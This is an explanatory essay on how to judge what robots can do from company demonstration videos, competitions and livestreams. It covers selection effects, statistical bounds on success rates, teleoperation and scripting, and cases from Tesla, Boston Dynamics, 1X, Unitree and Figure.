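# Robot competitions and company demonstrations as evidence of what robots can do

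## What it means to say that a robot can do a task

Most public evidence of what robots can do comes from company demonstrations and competitions. In a demonstration, the robot's maker chooses the task and the setting and shows the result in a video, on a stage or over a livestream. In a competition, robots from several teams attempt the same task under an organiser's rules, such as crossing a desert without a driver, playing football or running a long race on two legs. Nakajima (2026) argues in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* that videos have become the public's main source of information about what robots can do because few people ever handle an advanced one. The same clips also appear in investors' slide decks and in consultations on regulation.

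Headlines usually reduce the results of robot competitions and company demonstrations to a sentence like "this robot can fold shirts". That sentence leaves out which shirts the robot can fold and where, how often it succeeds, how fast it works, how much human help it gets, and how much preparation came first.

### The five missing facts

A robot that can handle one grey T-shirt laid flat on a black table under studio lamps may fail on a damp linen shirt from the bottom of a basket. Norton and Flynn (2024), in *Towards Using Multiple Iterated, Reproduced, and Replicated Experiments with Robots*, sort the conditions of a robot experiment into four groups: the objects, the task, the environment, and the input data the robot receives. Generalization is success with objects, places or conditions that the robot was not prepared for. A tester measures it by changing one of those groups, for example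 by swapping the shirts or dimming the lights, and running the trial again. Viewers tend to overestimate how well a robot generalizes. Nakajima asked people whether the robot in a video could do its task only in limited laboratory conditions or also in the real world. When the videos had no explanatory label, 46.1% of answers were right and 43.5% overestimated the robot.

Reliability is how often a robot succeeds, or how long it works between failures, over many attempts. It falls quickly as tasks get longer. If folding a shirt takes ten steps, each step works 95% of the time, and the robot cannot recover from a slip, it completes all ten steps only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). The robotics researcher Chris Paxton writes in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* that small errors pile up over a run, and that good control software compensates for them and recovers from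 partial failures.

Speed matters because a robot that needs eight minutes per shirt might be useful in a home overnight but too slow for a commercial laundry. Some makers now print the playback rate on the video ("2x speed"), so viewers can work out how fast the robot actually moved.

Human help is easy to undercount. An intervention is any human act that helps a robot during a run, from a remote correction to lifting it off the ground. When a robot is folding laundry, somebody also has to put the next crumpled shirt on the table. Researchers call this resetting the environment, and they do not usually count it as an intervention because it happens between runs. A laundry would still have to pay a person to do it.

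Preparation can be almost invisible. Norton and Flynn's "input data" may include three-dimensional models of the objects on the table, with the grasps planned in advance. A robot with that data could run without intervention, yet succeed because engineers had spent a week preparing it to handle one shirt.

A capability claim, meaning a statement that a robot can do a task, is complete only when it gives the conditions, success rate, speed and human help, including preparation. In an invented example, a robot can fold crumpled adult T-shirts of twelve kinds that it has never handled, on an ordinary kitchen table. It succeeded in 45 of 50 attempts and took 90 seconds on average, with no interventions after two hours of set-up. Other people could check this claim and repeat the test in another kitchen.

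### Who or what moves the robot

An autonomous robot senses, decides and acts without human input during the task, like a robot vacuum cleaner that steers around a chair somebody moved that morning. In shared control, a person chooses targets or corrects errors while the robot plans and carries out the movements, as when a driver picks a parking space and the car steers itself in. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements from a distance, using a joystick, headset or motion-capture suit. A radio-controlled toy car is teleoperated. In scripted motion, the robot replays movements that engineers prepared in advance, balancing automatically but making no decisions about its surroundings. The mechanical figures in a theme-park ride are also scripted, though they don't balance themselves. They turn and wave on schedule whether or not a boat is passing.

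The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines autonomy as the ability to perform tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention, and treats it as a matter of degree. Under its definitions, a remote manipulator that a person teleoperates is only a "robotic device", which lacks some of the characteristics of a robot. A draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), lists an "automatic mode" in which the machine executes programmed tasks, so "automatic" in a press release may mean only that the robot is following a script.

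A robot can be autonomous in some functions while a person controls others. For example, a humanoid's legs may balance autonomously while a person in a headset moves its hands, so autonomy has to be judged separately for walking, grasping and choosing what to do next. Shared control also has no natural boundary with full autonomy or full human control. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) rates the level of automation from 0 to 1. Most participants did not notice a difference of 0.1 between two settings, and correct answers outnumbered incorrect ones only from a difference of about 0.2.

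A viewer cannot tell by sight what is controlling a robot, because a camera records only how the limbs move, and the same motors carry out the commands whatever their source. A human operator can be in the next room or another city. In *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?*, Li, Dendo and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell a human operator from AI. They used one humanoid with the same face and cloned voice throughout, and either a human operator or a chain of AI programs controlled its speech, expressions and gestures. Fifty people watched eight clips of roughly 5 to 40 seconds and rated each from −10 (AI) to 10 (human). The average ratings for the two conditions differed by 0.34 points. The study used few clips, and they showed conversation, so it provides little evidence about folding or walking.

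Nakajima's experiment covers physical tasks and is far larger, with 9,341 people in six countries each watching 12 videos from a bank of 20. All the real footage came from the Robotics & AI Institute, Nakajima's own employer, which limits how widely the result applies but is also why the right answers were known. Without labels, people correctly judged whether a clip contained teleoperation 52.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were right about 64.7% of the teleoperated clips but only 44.6% of the others, so much of their apparent skill at spotting teleoperation was a general tendency to suspect it.

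People working beside a robot also can't always tell what is controlling it. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), twenty people did craft work with a robot that handed them objects, then guessed what had been controlling it. Thirteen guessed that it was autonomous, three guessed that it was teleoperated, and four were unsure. Fumbled handovers made people think the robot was autonomous, since they expected a human to avoid such errors, while smooth collaboration made them think a human was controlling it. If viewers of videos reason the same way, cutting the fumbles out of a film removes the cue they rely on.

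Demonstrations can also mislead when the robot's motion is scripted. In Science Friday's *What’s The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025), the journalist James Vincent repeated the term "blind gymnast", used by NVIDIA's director of robotics for a robot that backflips perfectly but cannot adapt to its surroundings. A simple test is to move the box that the robot is about to jump on, because a purely scripted robot will jump at the old spot. This test does not detect teleoperation, because the operator sees the box move too. To rule out an operator, an inspector has to cut the communication link or examine its logs, which is impossible with only a video.

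### Experiments and demonstrations

A viewer who knows the control mode still has to ask why this particular attempt is on show. In a 1988 paper on public experiments and "displays of virtuosity", the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished experiments from public demonstrations. The people running an experiment do not know what will happen, and they may argue afterwards about what did. A public demonstration is rehearsed, and its makers use it to persuade an audience of something they already know.

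Collins's best-known case is a train crash. On 17 July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, which sent spent nuclear fuel by rail to a reprocessing plant, drove a 239-ton train at 100 miles per hour into one of its fuel flasks. Millions watched on television. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, telling the cameras afterwards that doubters were "not going to be convinced by anything". The crash came at the end of a programme of about four years and more than a hundred tests on flask parts, models and other pieces. The National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit* likewise describes it as a demonstration within a series of tests. The engineers had good reason to expect the flask to hold, although the crash looked like a real test to the television audience.

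The crash was real and the flask survived it, but the audience could not judge how far the result applied to other collisions. Collins and Pinch, a fellow sociologist of science, write in *The Golem at Large* that the safety conclusions people drew from staged crashes of a train and an aeroplane were less clear than they appeared. They use the phrase "distance lends enchantment" for the underlying habit of seeing technical matters as simpler from further away. In physics, Europhysics News (2023) similarly separates discovery experiments, whose result nobody knows in advance, from demonstration experiments, which confirm what established theory already predicts.

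A company's shirt-folding video is a demonstration in Collins's sense, because the company knows before publishing it that the attempt worked. But the distinction is one of degree, since rehearsed shows can also go wrong, as when a robot falls over on stage. It is more practical to ask how likely failure was beforehand and whether the public would have seen it. A contest is closer to an experiment on both counts, because the organiser does not know who will finish and spectators see the robots that break down. However, teams do rehearse for contests and often know the task months ahead.

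### The attempts behind one success

The size of the problem with chosen attempts is a matter of simple probability. Suppose a robot succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, and that one attempt does not affect the next. It fails any given attempt with probability 1 − p, and fails all of k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of succeeding at least once in thirty tries. At five minutes a try, a team can film all thirty in an afternoon and use a successful one as its clip. A robot that succeeds 1% of the time has a 26% chance of at least one success in thirty tries, and needs 299 tries to reach 95%.

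This is a selection effect, the distortion that arises when the public sees only some attempts, robots or entrants. A robot that works 99% of the time and one that works 10% of the time will both almost certainly succeed at least once in thirty tries, so a clip of one success should hardly change a forecaster's estimate of reliability. The clip is still strong evidence that the task is within reach of the hardware and software, at least in that room and with whatever human help was on hand, because a robot that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts would have only a 0.3% chance of producing it in thirty tries.

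The formula treats attempts as independent, but real attempts are not fully independent. Engineers adjust the robot between takes, which improves the odds in later ones, while a worn gripper can spoil one take after another. A larger problem is that outsiders seldom know k, the number of attempts. Vincent described firms looking for investment as showing "only the highlights reel" in their footage.

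### What an unbroken run of successes proves

Now suppose that somebody does report every attempt, and that all n of them succeeded. The success rate could still be below 100%, since a mediocre robot can have a lucky day. Statisticians ask how low the true rate could be before a run of n successes became a surprise, and by convention they call a result surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. A robot with success rate p gets n successes in a row with probability p^n. Setting p^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives the 95% lower bound:

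p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Successes, with no failures | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

One success, even an honest one that wasn't picked from several attempts, is compatible with a robot that fails nineteen times in twenty. Twenty successes in twenty attempts support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the robot succeeds at least 86% of the time. With one failure in twenty, that lower bound falls to about 78%, though a company could still advertise the robot as "95% reliable".

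The bound holds only if the testers fixed the number of trials beforehand and counted all of them. A robot with an 80% success rate will eventually succeed twenty times in a row, after about 430 attempts on average, and a film of just those twenty would appear to support a lower bound of 86%. Deciding which attempts count is also difficult. When a robot drops a shirt, the team may count it as a failure, or may blame a flickering lamp and discard the trial. Collins and Pinch call the general problem the "experimenter's regress", in which nobody can be sure that a test was run properly without already knowing the right outcome.

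Collins and Pinch's account of the Patriot missile shows how far a success rate can fall when people count the same results more strictly. During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces fired Patriots at incoming Iraqi Scud missiles, and the first reports gave a 100% success rate. Later official figures fell to 60% overall, then to 25% "with confidence" and 9% "with complete confidence". Collins and Pinch warn that the low figures count only the Scuds that investigators were confident the Patriots had destroyed, so the real number may have been higher. Likewise, the 86% in the table is the rate that twenty successes are enough to support, and the robot's true rate may well be higher.

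The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Norton and Flynn cite an experiment that two laboratories ran with matching set-ups, in which performance varied by 20%. The experimenters called absolute performance numbers on a benchmark task "meaningless" and recommended that each laboratory rank robots against its own baseline. That seems too strong for a customer who wants to know whether the shirts will get folded, but it is a fair warning against assuming that a success rate measured in one room will hold in another.

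For work that runs continuously, such as patrolling a warehouse, hours between failures make a better measure than successes per attempt. If failures arrive at a constant average rate r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives rT = 2.996, so with no failure in T hours the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

3/T.

An eight-hour shift without a failure is compatible with a robot that fails every 2.7 hours on average. To show that failures come less than once in a thousand hours, a tester needs about 3,000 hours without one, and the figure is meaningless unless each intervention counts as a failure. These calculations assume a constant failure rate, which is their weak point. Paxton lists heat build-up and backlash (looseness in the gears) among the hardware factors that often matter more than the algorithm, and both can get worse during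 a shift. A hundred robots running for one hour each would give 100 hours of testing but might never show a fault that appears in the sixth hour.

### Winners and finishers

In a contest, a robot's maker can't choose which attempt to show, but the winner is still selected as the best of many entrants. If twenty robots enter a race, each with an independent 10% chance of finishing, the chance that at least one finishes is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The headline will probably be that a robot completed the course, although each robot in the race would fail nine times out of ten.

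Luck also tends to make the winning time faster than the winner's average. If twenty equally good robots have times that vary from run to run around an average of 60 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10, the fastest will typically finish in about 41 minutes, but its expected time in another run would still be 60. Real entrants differ in quality, so a real winner owes its place to some mixture of merit and luck, and a single race is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

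The share of finishers avoids this, because it counts every robot that started. In the example, about two robots in twenty would finish, so 10% fairly describes the field, but it doesn't show how reliable each robot is. Two finishers in twenty could mean twenty robots that each finish one time in ten, or two that always finish and eighteen that never do. A forecaster would want to know which, and could find out from repeated heats. The finishers would change from heat to heat in the first case and would be the same two every time in the second.

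The robots that compete are a selected group. Teams that withdraw the week before are not counted unless the organiser reports entries as well as starters, and some robots never enter. Paxton thinks a real comparison of the leading humanoids would have to look like a human competition, for instance a race to load a dishwasher in a test kitchen, and that the major companies currently have "too much to lose and too little to gain" from taking part. If that is right, a low share of finishers may understate what the best robots in the world can do, even though the winner of the same contest performs better than a typical entrant.

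## Edited company videos

Companies publish edited videos of their robots to win customers and investors. They choose the task, the setting and which attempts to show. For many robots, these videos are the only public evidence of what they can do. People outside the company don't see the filming, so a video can mislead viewers even if all of its footage is real.

### How a video can overstate ability

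A company that wants to film its humanoid doing something impressive must first choose a task, and people tend to judge a robot's task by how hard they would find it themselves. Physical Intelligence, a start-up that builds AI models to control robots, attributes this habit to evolution. Our ancestors handled objects every day and rarely had to do calculus, so we find picking things up easy and mathematics hard.

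Acrobatics can be easier for robots than everyday tasks. Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) describes how engineers once wrote equations for each movement but now train a neural network on countless simulated runs until it can keep the body balanced and coordinated. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". It is much harder to predict how a pillow or a bag of crisps will change shape when a hand closes on it. Speakers at a conference covered in Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) warned that many humanoids still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water.

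The company then prepares the setting. Engineers can train the robot with the same table, lamps and shirt that will appear in the video, and many past demonstrations were so brittle that a change in lighting could make them fail. Equipment in the room can also help the robot. For example, a drone that gets its position from cameras fixed around a laboratory can fly more precisely than one that relies on its own sensors. *Interpreting Robot Tech Demo Videos*, from the podcast Hacking Academia, compares drones with and without this help to explain why demonstrations sometimes seem to get worse over time. A drone that flies less precisely may be more advanced because it flies without the outside cameras.

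Engineers can script the robot's motion in advance and put the robot and the shirt on marked spots so that the replayed movement lines up with the shirt. Alternatively, an operator out of frame can teleoperate the hands. Nakajima's results suggest that few viewers would notice.

A crew can film until an attempt works, and cuts make this far easier. If a robot gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes all ten in a row about once in 1,024 runs (0.5 to the tenth power). If the crew can stop after each step and restart from there, the robot needs two tries per step on average, or about twenty in all, to produce footage of the same ten successes.

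Finally, an editor can speed up the footage. At four times normal speed, an eight-minute fold takes two minutes. Viewers can detect this by timing a falling object. A spoon takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a 75-centimetre table, which is about twelve frames of video at 30 frames per second. If it lands in three frames, the video is playing at about four times normal speed.

| How the video overstates ability | Possible trace on screen | Disclosure that would settle it |
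|---|---|---|
| A task that only looks hard | None | Success rates on ordinary tasks as well as the filmed one |
| A setting tuned to the robot | The same table, object and lighting in every shot; tracking cameras on the walls | Which objects and rooms the robot trained on, and whether the filmed ones were new to it |
| Scripted motion | Identical movements in repeated shots; no reaction when an object shifts | Which movements engineers prepared in advance, and what the robot senses while it moves |
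| Hidden teleoperation | An operator, glove or headset in frame or in a reflection | Who or what controlled the legs, the hands and the choice of action, with every intervention |
| Choice of take | Usually none | The number of attempts and of successes |
| Cuts | Objects or shadows that jump between shots | One continuous recording of the whole run |
| Speeding up | Things that fall too fast, people who hurry | The playback rate and the real time taken |

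Roboticists have asked for notices of this kind for years. Payne's *Hizook on video ethics in robotics research* describes an older proposal to label teleoperation, scripting and sped-up footage, and to mention any tether, since a cable can hold a robot upright as well as supply power or a fast data link. These omissions need not be deliberate. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, a study of robotics laboratories, found that human labour disappears from demonstrations partly because the people doing it have learned to see it as insignificant. Someone may therefore sincerely describe a demonstration as "autonomous" without mentioning the technician who straightened the shirt.

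### Tesla's 2016 self-driving video

In October 2016 Tesla published a nearly four-minute film of one of its Model X cars driving through side streets, along a highway and into a parking lot. In the opening text, Tesla stated that the man in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Carpenter (2023), in *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line*, notes that the man never takes the steering wheel. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the film with the words "no human input at all".

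Almost six years later, Ashok Elluswamy described under oath how Tesla made the film. Elluswamy, Tesla's director of software for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, testified in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a 2018 crash that killed Walter Huang, an Apple engineer. Elluswamy had worked on the film as an engineer and, according to *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*, sat in the back seat during filming.

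The car in Tesla's self-driving video followed a predetermined route, which the team had mapped in 3D, from a house in Menlo Park, California, to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took over during test runs, and the team needed several takes to get a run without human intervention. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report, adds that a car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot when the team tried to show it parking with no driver. The car in the video obeys traffic lights, but the version of Autopilot that customers had at the time could not handle them.

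Some headlines called the film faked, which goes further than the testimony supports. Elluswamy did not describe anyone steering during the published take. But The Verge's *Tesla staged Autopilot demo video, says director of software* reports that he could not recall whether the man in the driver's seat had pressed the accelerator or the brake, so whether the car drove without human input remains unsettled. At best, the film proves that a Model X with special software and a prepared map completed one route once. Mapping a route is not cheating in itself, since a taxi company could map every street it serves, but Tesla was selling cars to people who would drive them on streets that nobody had mapped for them.

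Elluswamy said the film was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system". Musk had told the team much the same in an email quoted by The Verge. He wrote that it was "fine to hardcode some of it" for a demo, because production code would follow, and that he would present the drive as something a Tesla *will* be able to do. But Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023) found that Musk also dictated the opening text, which was in the present tense, so the public took the film as a claim about what the car could already do, although staff knew it was a forecast.

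Viewers could not see any of the missing facts on screen. The New York Times reported the mapping and the crash in 2021, citing anonymous sources, and the testimony became public only in January 2023, because of a lawsuit over a death. In December 2025 the California DMV also announced its finding that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading terms for Tesla's driver assistance (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

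### The Optimus shirt clip

In the second well-known case, on 15 January 2024, Musk posted a short clip of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, taking a black shirt out of a basket and slowly folding it on a table. The caption was "Optimus folds a shirt". New Atlas' *Busted* recounts that a viewer soon pointed out a control glove poking into the frame. Musk then added, 23 minutes after the original post, that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously.

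Business Insider's *Elon Musk's latest Tesla robot video shows it folding a shirt* (2024) describes part of a gloved hand moving in and out of view at the far right, which seems to match the robot's movements. It also gives the rest of Musk's correction, in which he promised that a future Optimus would not need "a fixed table with box that has only one shirt". Musk therefore disclosed the prepared setting as well as the operator.

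The caption was literally true, since the robot's hands did fold the shirt, but viewers assumed that its software was controlling them. If the camera had pointed slightly further left, the video would have shown no sign of human control. Some viewers wrongly suspected computer graphics, and one posted a slow-motion version as evidence that the shirt was moving by itself. Within hours, thousands of people inspecting the video had produced both a correct explanation and a wrong one, and the question was settled only when Musk admitted how it was done.

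Other companies responded by stating that their robots worked without remote control, and Gizmodo's *Robot Makers Try to Reassure Public They're Legit* gives examples from the following months. The Chinese company Astribot printed "no teleoperation" in the corner of a video in which its robot irons and folds shirts, and Sanctuary AI of Canada labelled its robot "autonomous". Brett Adcock, co-founder of the humanoid maker Figure, wrote that one of its videos involved no teleoperation and was shot continuously at normal speed.

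Adcock's statement addresses three of the seven problems in the table, but not how many takes the crew shot or how far it had adapted the room to the robot. Viewers also have only the company's word for it. Still, a company risks more trouble by making a false statement than by staying silent and letting viewers draw the wrong conclusion, so the label has some value as evidence. Once competitors routinely label their videos "autonomous", an unlabelled clip of a robot folding laundry also deserves more suspicion than before.

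### How often Atlas fell

The American robotics company Boston Dynamics has disclosed how often a robot failed during the filming of a video, which most companies leave out. In its 2021 parkour film, two Atlas humanoids run, jump, vault over a beam and finish with synchronised backflips. The company's blog post *Leaps, Bounds, and Backflips* states that Atlas got the vault right "about half of the time" during filming. In the other runs, it got over the beam, then lost its balance and fell backward.

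A companion post, Boston Dynamics' *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, follows the technicians through the day. That morning, a senior technician estimated a roughly even chance that both robots would get through the day without a repair. One of the robots fell on the vault twice in the first four runs. On the fifth, a hydraulic hose in a robot's left leg failed and sprayed fluid over the course. The technicians replaced the hose, and the robots stayed on their feet through several more runs until they produced the near-perfect one used in the film.

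According to the company's controls lead, Ben Stephens, every other movement also had a small chance of failure, so the whole routine must have succeeded less than half the time. The posts also show that viewers would have badly misjudged which part was difficult. Many people would find the vault far easier than a backflip, but Atlas has no spine or shoulder blades to help it over the beam, and its arms are weak for its heavy torso.

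Boston Dynamics was similarly open about how Atlas was controlled. In its earlier dance and gymnastics films, Atlas adjusted its balance but did not sense its surroundings, so those performances were scripted. For the parkour, the robot used what it saw to select and adapt movements from a small set of templates. The Robot Report explains that engineers designed the vault on a computer beforehand and a controller on the robot adapted it during the run. The parkour was therefore somewhere between scripted and fully autonomous. The robot could adjust to a gap of a different width, but it presumably could not have handled an obstacle that matched none of its templates.

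Boston Dynamics gave a success rate of about 80% in the description of an earlier gymnastics video, according to Digital Trends' *Boston Dynamics shows off Atlas robot doing parkour in new video*. That figure would be more useful with the number of attempts. At 95% confidence, four successes in five attempts would support a success rate of at least about 34%, while 80 in 100 would support at least about 72%.

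This example sets a high standard of candour, but Boston Dynamics had little to lose by meeting it. Atlas was a research platform that nobody could buy, and stories of burst hoses are good publicity for engineers who push machines to their limits. A start-up taking orders for a household robot would have more to lose. The figure appeared in a blog post, so people who came across the film on social media saw two robots that never fell.

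### Advice for viewers

In June 2026, Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* gathered advice from roboticists. Dipam Patel, a doctoral researcher at Purdue University, recommends taking any video with "a very big pinch of salt" unless the company or a research paper explicitly describes the robot as completely autonomous. In practice, that means assuming a person is controlling the robot remotely unless there is such a statement.

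The rule suits slow work with the hands, which an operator can do well with gloves and a headset. It suits acrobatics less, because the usual shortcut there is to prepare the movement in advance. Understanding AI points out that the humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree were not teleoperated in their well-known dance routines. It is safer to assume from a backflip video that the robot could do that flip on that floor and perhaps little else.

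Patel would next ask whether the robot is in a new environment or repeating a task where it learned it. He also advises checking the playback speed, since robots are usually very slow. Ars Technica adds that a label of two or four times normal speed could mean that the robot takes two or four times as long as a person, but this is true only if the sped-up robot moves at a human pace. Many robots look slow even when sped up, so it is better to work out the real time and compare it with the time a person takes to do the same job.

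Two other experts in the guide are more concerned with what viewers assume beyond what a video shows. Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, says people who see a humanoid robot dance assume it can do whatever a human dancer can, and that many start-ups exploit this to raise money. Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, asks whether a robot that pours a glass of wine could pour from any bottle into any glass in any room. He thinks one demonstration can hardly ever answer that, and wants large-scale measured trials in real surroundings. Both men run companies that compete for the same investors as the makers of flashier videos, but they are right that a single success is weak evidence of how often a robot will succeed.

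Sceptical viewers can also overcorrect. Hacking Academia recommends being critical of videos meant to deflate hype. These videos can be selective too, so a compilation of robots falling over is no better evidence of the usual success rate than a reel of perfect backflips.

### What a video can prove

A single genuine take is enough to show that a robot can perform a certain movement. If Atlas lands a backflip on film, its motors are strong enough, its joints fast enough and its sensors good enough for a backflip, however many times it fell first.

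Even a teleoperated clip is evidence of what a robot's hardware can do. New Atlas criticized Tesla for the shirt video but accepted that the hardware looked capable of all kinds of fine movement. If an operator can fold a shirt with the robot's hands, the hands are good enough for the task and the remaining obstacle is software. This may not be new information. Karol Hausman, another co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that teleoperated robots could clean an entire house more than a decade ago. In his view, intelligence has always been the bottleneck, and a beautiful new mechanical hand does little to remove it. Hausman's company sells that intelligence, so he has a stake in this view, but it is hard to explain otherwise why a robot can clean only when a person controls it.

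Hausman also told Understanding AI that people, himself included, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics", and gave the example of picking up a Coke can, which is very difficult for a robot. If a specialist cannot trust his sense of what is impressive, a forecaster should put little weight on how impressive a video looks and ask what limitations it rules out. An uncut, real-time shot of a robot picking up cans it has never seen, in a stranger's kitchen, would rule out far more than a video of a backflip.

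Videos also tend to show new abilities before contests do. Boston Dynamics filmed its parkour in 2021, four years before Beijing held the first World Humanoid Robot Games. A contest needs an organiser, rules and several teams that can attempt the task, whereas a company can film its first success on the day it happens. A forecaster who ignored videos would learn of many abilities years late, and would never learn of those developed by companies that don't enter contests.

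Demonstrations can be a good reason to change a forecast. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who formerly worked at Google X, told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six. He had expected a much longer wait before a robot could plausibly do something useful in a human space, even as a demonstration. But he did not treat the demonstrations as finished products, and pointed out that Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009 but he could not buy a ride until 2024. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Understanding AI, wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years.

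## Live demonstrations and long livestreams

A company that shows its robot live can't choose among takes, cut between steps or speed up the footage, so viewers see the whole attempt, including any falls. But the company still picks the task and the setting, and it can have someone out of view control the robot.

Going live is also a sign of confidence. If a public failure would hurt a company ten times as much as a success would help it, the company should go ahead only if it thinks the chance of success is above about 91% (10 in 11). But that confidence is in the whole arrangement, not just the robot, and two of the easiest ways to reach 91% are to rehearse a single routine and to have a person control the robot. A film crew can reshoot a failed attempt, so a company has a stronger motive to use scripts and operators on a stage than in a studio.

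### Tesla's robot bartenders

On 10 October 2024 Tesla invited investors, analysts and fans to "We, Robot", an event at a film studio lot near Los Angeles where it launched a driverless taxi. Optimus robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with the guests. This was the first time people from outside Tesla could interact with the robots directly. Musk told the crowd that Optimus would be able to babysit, mow the lawn and get the groceries, and did not mention any human operators on the webcast.

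Four days later, Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) cited people familiar with the matter who said Tesla employees elsewhere had overseen many of the interactions. The same people said the robots walked without outside control. Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to get the software ready.

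Some of this is also on the record. A video that appears to come from the event shows an Optimus bartender saying that it is "assisted by a human". Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) quotes Milan Kovac, an Optimus engineer, who wrote that "of course they were human assisted to some extent". Operators certainly took part, but Kovac did not specify how much they did, and the claim about walking rests on the anonymous sources.

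Seeing the robots up close rather than on film didn't help the guests much in telling whether people were controlling them. Gene Munster, an investor, said afterwards that he had been "fooled". Ordering a drink from a robot, or moving the box it is about to jump on, can rule out a fixed script but not a human operator, who usually responds better than software.

Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, called the show "more a demonstration of degrees of freedom and agility" (degrees of freedom are the independent ways a robot's joints can move). That description is fair, because the show demonstrated that a person could pour drinks with Optimus's hands but not whether its software could. Tesla responded to the controversy by posting footage it had selected itself, which showed Optimus walking around a Tesla facility, with text claiming that the robot could explore unfamiliar spaces autonomously.

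### The fall in Miami

Tesla invited the public to see Optimus again on 6 and 7 December 2025, at an exhibit in its Miami Design District showroom about the robot and the company's driver-assistance system (Tesla, *The Future of Autonomy Visualized*, 2025). *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a video from the event, posted to Reddit, in which an Optimus handing out water bottles knocks some off a desk, raises both hands towards its head and falls backward.

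Some viewers thought the robot was copying an operator who had just pulled off a virtual-reality headset. This is a plausible guess, since it would explain both the gesture and the loss of balance, and Tesla had trained its robots with workers in headsets and motion-capture suits. There is good evidence that the robot fell, but nobody has established why, and Tesla did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions.

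Musk had said in October that an Optimus practising martial arts was "AI, not tele-operated", and that nobody was controlling the one that did kung fu at a film premiere. Both statements were about other occasions, so an operator in Miami would not contradict them. Even if nobody was controlling the robot at the premiere, it may not have been choosing its own moves, because kung fu is well suited to scripted motion.

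The clip also reverses the usual selection effect by showing a failure rather than a success. Tesla's showroom was open for six hours on the Saturday alone, but people are unlikely to post videos of a robot successfully handing over a bottle. One fall on video in a weekend could come from a robot that falls every hour or one that falls every few days, so the clip is weak evidence of how often Optimus falls.

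### When the maker explains the control

Tesla's trouble in 2024 came largely from not disclosing that people were operating its robots remotely. The humanoid maker 1X was open about teleoperation when it launched NEO, a home robot, in October 2025. Remote operators controlled much of what NEO did in the launch demonstrations, and 1X presented them as part of the service, for chores the robot could not yet do by itself.

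This openness lets viewers credit the hardware without mistaking the operator's skill for the robot's. Customers may not mind a remote operator washing their dishes, although some will object to a stranger seeing their kitchen. But the company has to pay wages for every minute of remote work. Forecasters should therefore ask what share of working time needs an operator and how quickly that share falls, which a launch event cannot show.

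Unitree's humanoids danced at the Spring Festival Gala, China's televised Lunar New Year show, in February 2026. The performance was autonomous in the sense that nobody steered the robots while they danced, but it was choreographed, so it counts as scripted motion.

A group routine is a harder test of balance than a solo one. If each of twenty robots has a 99% chance of staying upright, the chance that all twenty do is only 82%, assuming that they fall independently and not from a shared cause such as a slippery floor. Under that assumption, a single live performance without a fall is good evidence that each robot performs that routine reliably. The performance is no evidence that they could dance on a different stage or react to a child who wanders into the line.

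### Figure's 200-hour livestream

Figure's May 2026 demonstration was much longer than any of these, and its task was duller. Scott Walter, a robotics veteran, had argued that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they matched human speed and worked an eight-hour shift without intervention. According to Glitchwire's *Figure's F.03 Humanoids Run 24 Hours Without a Failure*, Adcock replied by promising a livestream the next day, and it began on 13 May.

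A Figure 03 robot, about 1.70 metres tall and 60 kilograms, stood at a conveyor. It had to find the barcode on a small package, pick the package up and place it barcode-down on the belt. One robot worked while two others waited on wireless chargers. A battery lasts about four hours, so when the working robot ran low, it signalled for a replacement and walked off to charge. Figure's Helix 02 software controlled the robots from their onboard computers.

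Figure kept its robots running after a first day without a failure. heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports a final total of 249,560 packages in 200 hours over eight days, or 2.89 seconds per package, including every change of robot. Adcock had reported close to 60,000 packages after about 50 hours, or about 3 seconds each, so the line got slightly faster during the run. Overheating or worn joints would probably have slowed it down.

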